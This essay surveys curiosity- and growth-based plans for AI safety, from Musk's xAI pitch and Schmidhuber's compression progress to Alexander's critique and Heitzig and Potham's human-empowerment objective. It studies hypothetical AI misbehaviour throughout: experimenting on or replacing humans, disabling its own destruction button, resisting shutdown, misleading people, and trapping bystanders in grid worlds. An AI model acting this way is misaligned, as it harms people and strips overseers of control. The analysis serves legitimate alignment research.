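Elon Musk wants a curious AI because he thinks it would keep humanity alive. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to program.

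Musk gave a fuller version in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that an AI has to be curious and to exist in order to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. He said it would also want to see what becomes of humanity. Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to protect areas for them. Patel then asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose the information associated with humanity. He called all this a matter of probability, and he doesn't expect people to stay in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are.

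Musk's view is more plausible once an AI can use the whole Sun, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If each tenfold increase in energy adds one unit of capability, taking Earth's share as well would add about 0.0000000002 units, so even slight curiosity about people could outweigh that gain. But an AI that hasn't left Earth faces a different choice, because people use or own most of the resources it can reach.

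Schmidhuber, who wrote the formula for compression progress, expects AIs to lose interest in people. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that they will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but later much more interested in one another. His formula implies the same, because an agent gets no reward from a record it can't compress any further. He therefore relies partly on distance, expecting the AIs to emigrate to space because it has a billion times more sunlight than Earth.

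In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber compares people living alongside smarter AIs to ants, which humans have not set out to kill. But he concedes to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. In Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he still expects AI scientists to want to protect life because their own origins fascinate them. If compression progress were their only goal, they would have that motive only while they could still learn something from life.

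Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. An AI could likewise find people interesting without wanting them to flourish. It might make half of them suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand and study the rest in simulations that take few resources. After a thousand years of studying people, it might decide that intelligent lizards would teach it more.

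Alexander also suspects that something dull, such as random noise, would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than people do. Noise would satisfy agents rewarded for surprise. Agents rewarded for information gain or compression progress ignore noise because they can't learn from it, but they would eventually ignore people they had fully understood for the same reason. Musk needs an AI that loses interest in noise but never in people. Rewarding learning progress might come close if people kept inventing things worth learning, such as new music and new sciences, and if they remained a better source of learning than anything the AI could build for itself, including Yudkowsky's encryption device.

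Later critics have added little to this argument but have stressed how hard curiosity would be to instil. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths, and that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. This shows how badly an instruction can misfire, though Grok was not a test of an AI trained to be curious. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* describes maximal curiosity as about as hard to instil as good values. In Alexander's example of how training might go wrong, an AI rewarded for exploring comes to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to have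 if the solar system were empty.

Musk told Patel that reality is the best check on training, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done.

Of the three limits, only a rate cap gives much support to Musk's hope. If people could teach the AI 1,000 points' worth and it got credit for only 10 points a year, they could supply it for 100 years, and it would have a reason to protect them. But detailed scans might serve as well as living people, and the reason would disappear when the supply ran out. A milestone in understanding people would remove the reason to keep them as soon as the AI reached it. A price on resource use could make matters worse. If an AI in charge of the world had to count people's food and heating as its own use of resources, it would have a reason to replace them with a crude simulation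 that used less.

### Growth as one value among several

Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. Musk now wants more than curiosity too. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that in a December interview he said developers should try to give AI the values of freedom of thought and action.

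Giving the agent a second value doesn't determine how much growth it would take for the agent to sacrifice that value. Suppose an agent scores outcomes by adding its growth to w times a measure of human welfare, which runs from 0 to 100 and now stands at 70. If growth has no upper limit, enough of it can make up for the loss of all 70 points, however large the designers make w. But if growth stops counting 40 points above the agent's present level, it can add at most 40 points to the score. The agent might then still accept a 30-point fall in welfare if w = 1, but if w = 10, no amount of growth makes up for a fall of more than 4 points.

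A milestone cap ruins growth as a sole aim, but it is useful when the agent also aims at human welfare. After reaching its milestone, such an agent can keep learning whenever that helps people. It also has a reason not to recheck its score forever, since the checks use resources that could improve welfare. The weak point is now the welfare measure, which could fail as easily as any other fixed target.

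### Growth only as a means

For now, Alexander would rather have AIs that follow orders. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious and, if it started vivisecting people, order it to stop. He would have no such control over an AI whose final goal was curiosity. An order-following AI is also more useful for ordinary work, so developers can find its faults before they build a superintelligence. If they asked a curious AI for help with alignment, it might study insects instead because it found them more interesting.

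Growth would then serve whatever people asked for, which could still include science or better tools. Designers could also keep curiosity as a training aid, as Schmidhuber intended.

This gives up some of the openness that made growth attractive. Dewey distrusted fixed ends, and Alexander worries that AIs with exactly our present values could permanently end moral progress. People once accepted slavery, and some eventually noticed that it contradicted their other principles. Alexander imagines an AI that starts from the idea of morality found in human writing and reasons its way to something more consistent. He thinks that developers would get this wrong if they tried it first, and that they should begin by getting AIs to follow orders at all.

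### Rewarding the growth of people's abilities

Designers could instead make people's abilities the thing that grows. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that increases people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop this approach further. Their AI doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. For each goal g that a person might have, it estimates C_g, the chance that the person would achieve it, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

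I = log₂ Σ C_g²

Squaring the chance of achieving each goal favours reliability. Leaving aside goals already met, eight goals that a person is certain to achieve give 3 bits, while eight that they would achieve half the time give only 1 bit.

This measure also accounts for human mistakes. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option.

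| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 |

An AI that maximised Klyubin and colleagues' measure would offer as many options as possible, but this one would stop at about 19. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delays matter little, it does best to ask once before acting.

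To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one rises to 6 bits and the other falls to zero, the simple total rises from 2 bits to 6, but P falls to −0.02. No gain to one person can offset the other's loss of their last bit.

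Some side effects are less welcome. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce the power of the people it helps. Its research might yield findings that only it could understand, so its power could grow faster than theirs. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more goals. Heitzig and Potham base these conclusions on small mathematical examples and informal reasoning, and call for independent attempts to find flaws. They also suggest using human power as a constraint, so that an AI could pursue another goal, such as its own growth, only if human power didn't fall below its starting level. In some situations, though, no plan might meet that condition.

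It matters a lot whose power the AI counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in small grid worlds where a bystander was also trying to reach goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over future events than it would with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 per row.

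| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, and others trapped the bystander in a corner. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants working from an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, and so stopped the bystander from moving. An assistant rewarded for empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to do this. Yang and colleagues count even a slight loss of influence, so the percentages don't measure how badly bystanders fared.

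Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment, and it made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them could do.

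### How fast should a good life improve?

Under a rate cap, slow growth is a restraint accepted for safety. Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) asks how fast a life has to improve to be good, which makes the pace of improvement part of what is valued.

People get used to good fortune. Yudkowsky cites studies in which lottery winners, within a few years or even months, were not significantly happier than average. A good life may therefore have to keep getting better. People also tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so their lives might have to improve by a steady percentage.

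Suppose a mind needs the value it enjoys to grow by 2% a year, and that the value it can enjoy grows with the cube of its size. The mind then has to become ten times larger about every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so Yudkowsky calculates that such a life could last about 28,000 years. That figure assumes 80 tenfold increases, starting from a single atom. A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 increases, or about 19,000 years.

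If a fixed addition each year is enough, a life could last until the end of the universe under many cosmological theories. There would even be room for children. If minds and population both grow linearly, their total size grows with the square of time. Yudkowsky thought that expansion at the speed of light would allow growth with the cube of time. A commenter replied that, under general relativity, the information a sphere can hold grows only with the square of its radius, but that is still fast enough.

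Yudkowsky's 2% is a minimum, so it pushes a mind to expand, whereas a cap holds it back. A goal that valued a particular pace would need to score both slower and faster growth lower. If the preferred gain were 10 points a year, for example, a gain of 5 might count as 5 and a gain of 30 as −10. An agent with this goal would avoid rushing, while a capped agent merely gets no extra credit for it. But the first agent would still want a long life in which to keep improving, so it would have the same reason to resist being switched off.

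That is less of a problem when the lives that improve are human. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives an AI a reason to match people's pace, because options are worth little to people who can't yet use them. In the menu example, suppose practice makes someone 100 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, up from 20 times. The best menu then grows from 19 options to 99, and the person's power grows from 2.4 bits to 4.7. An AI rewarded for that power would do better to teach people first and add options as they learned.
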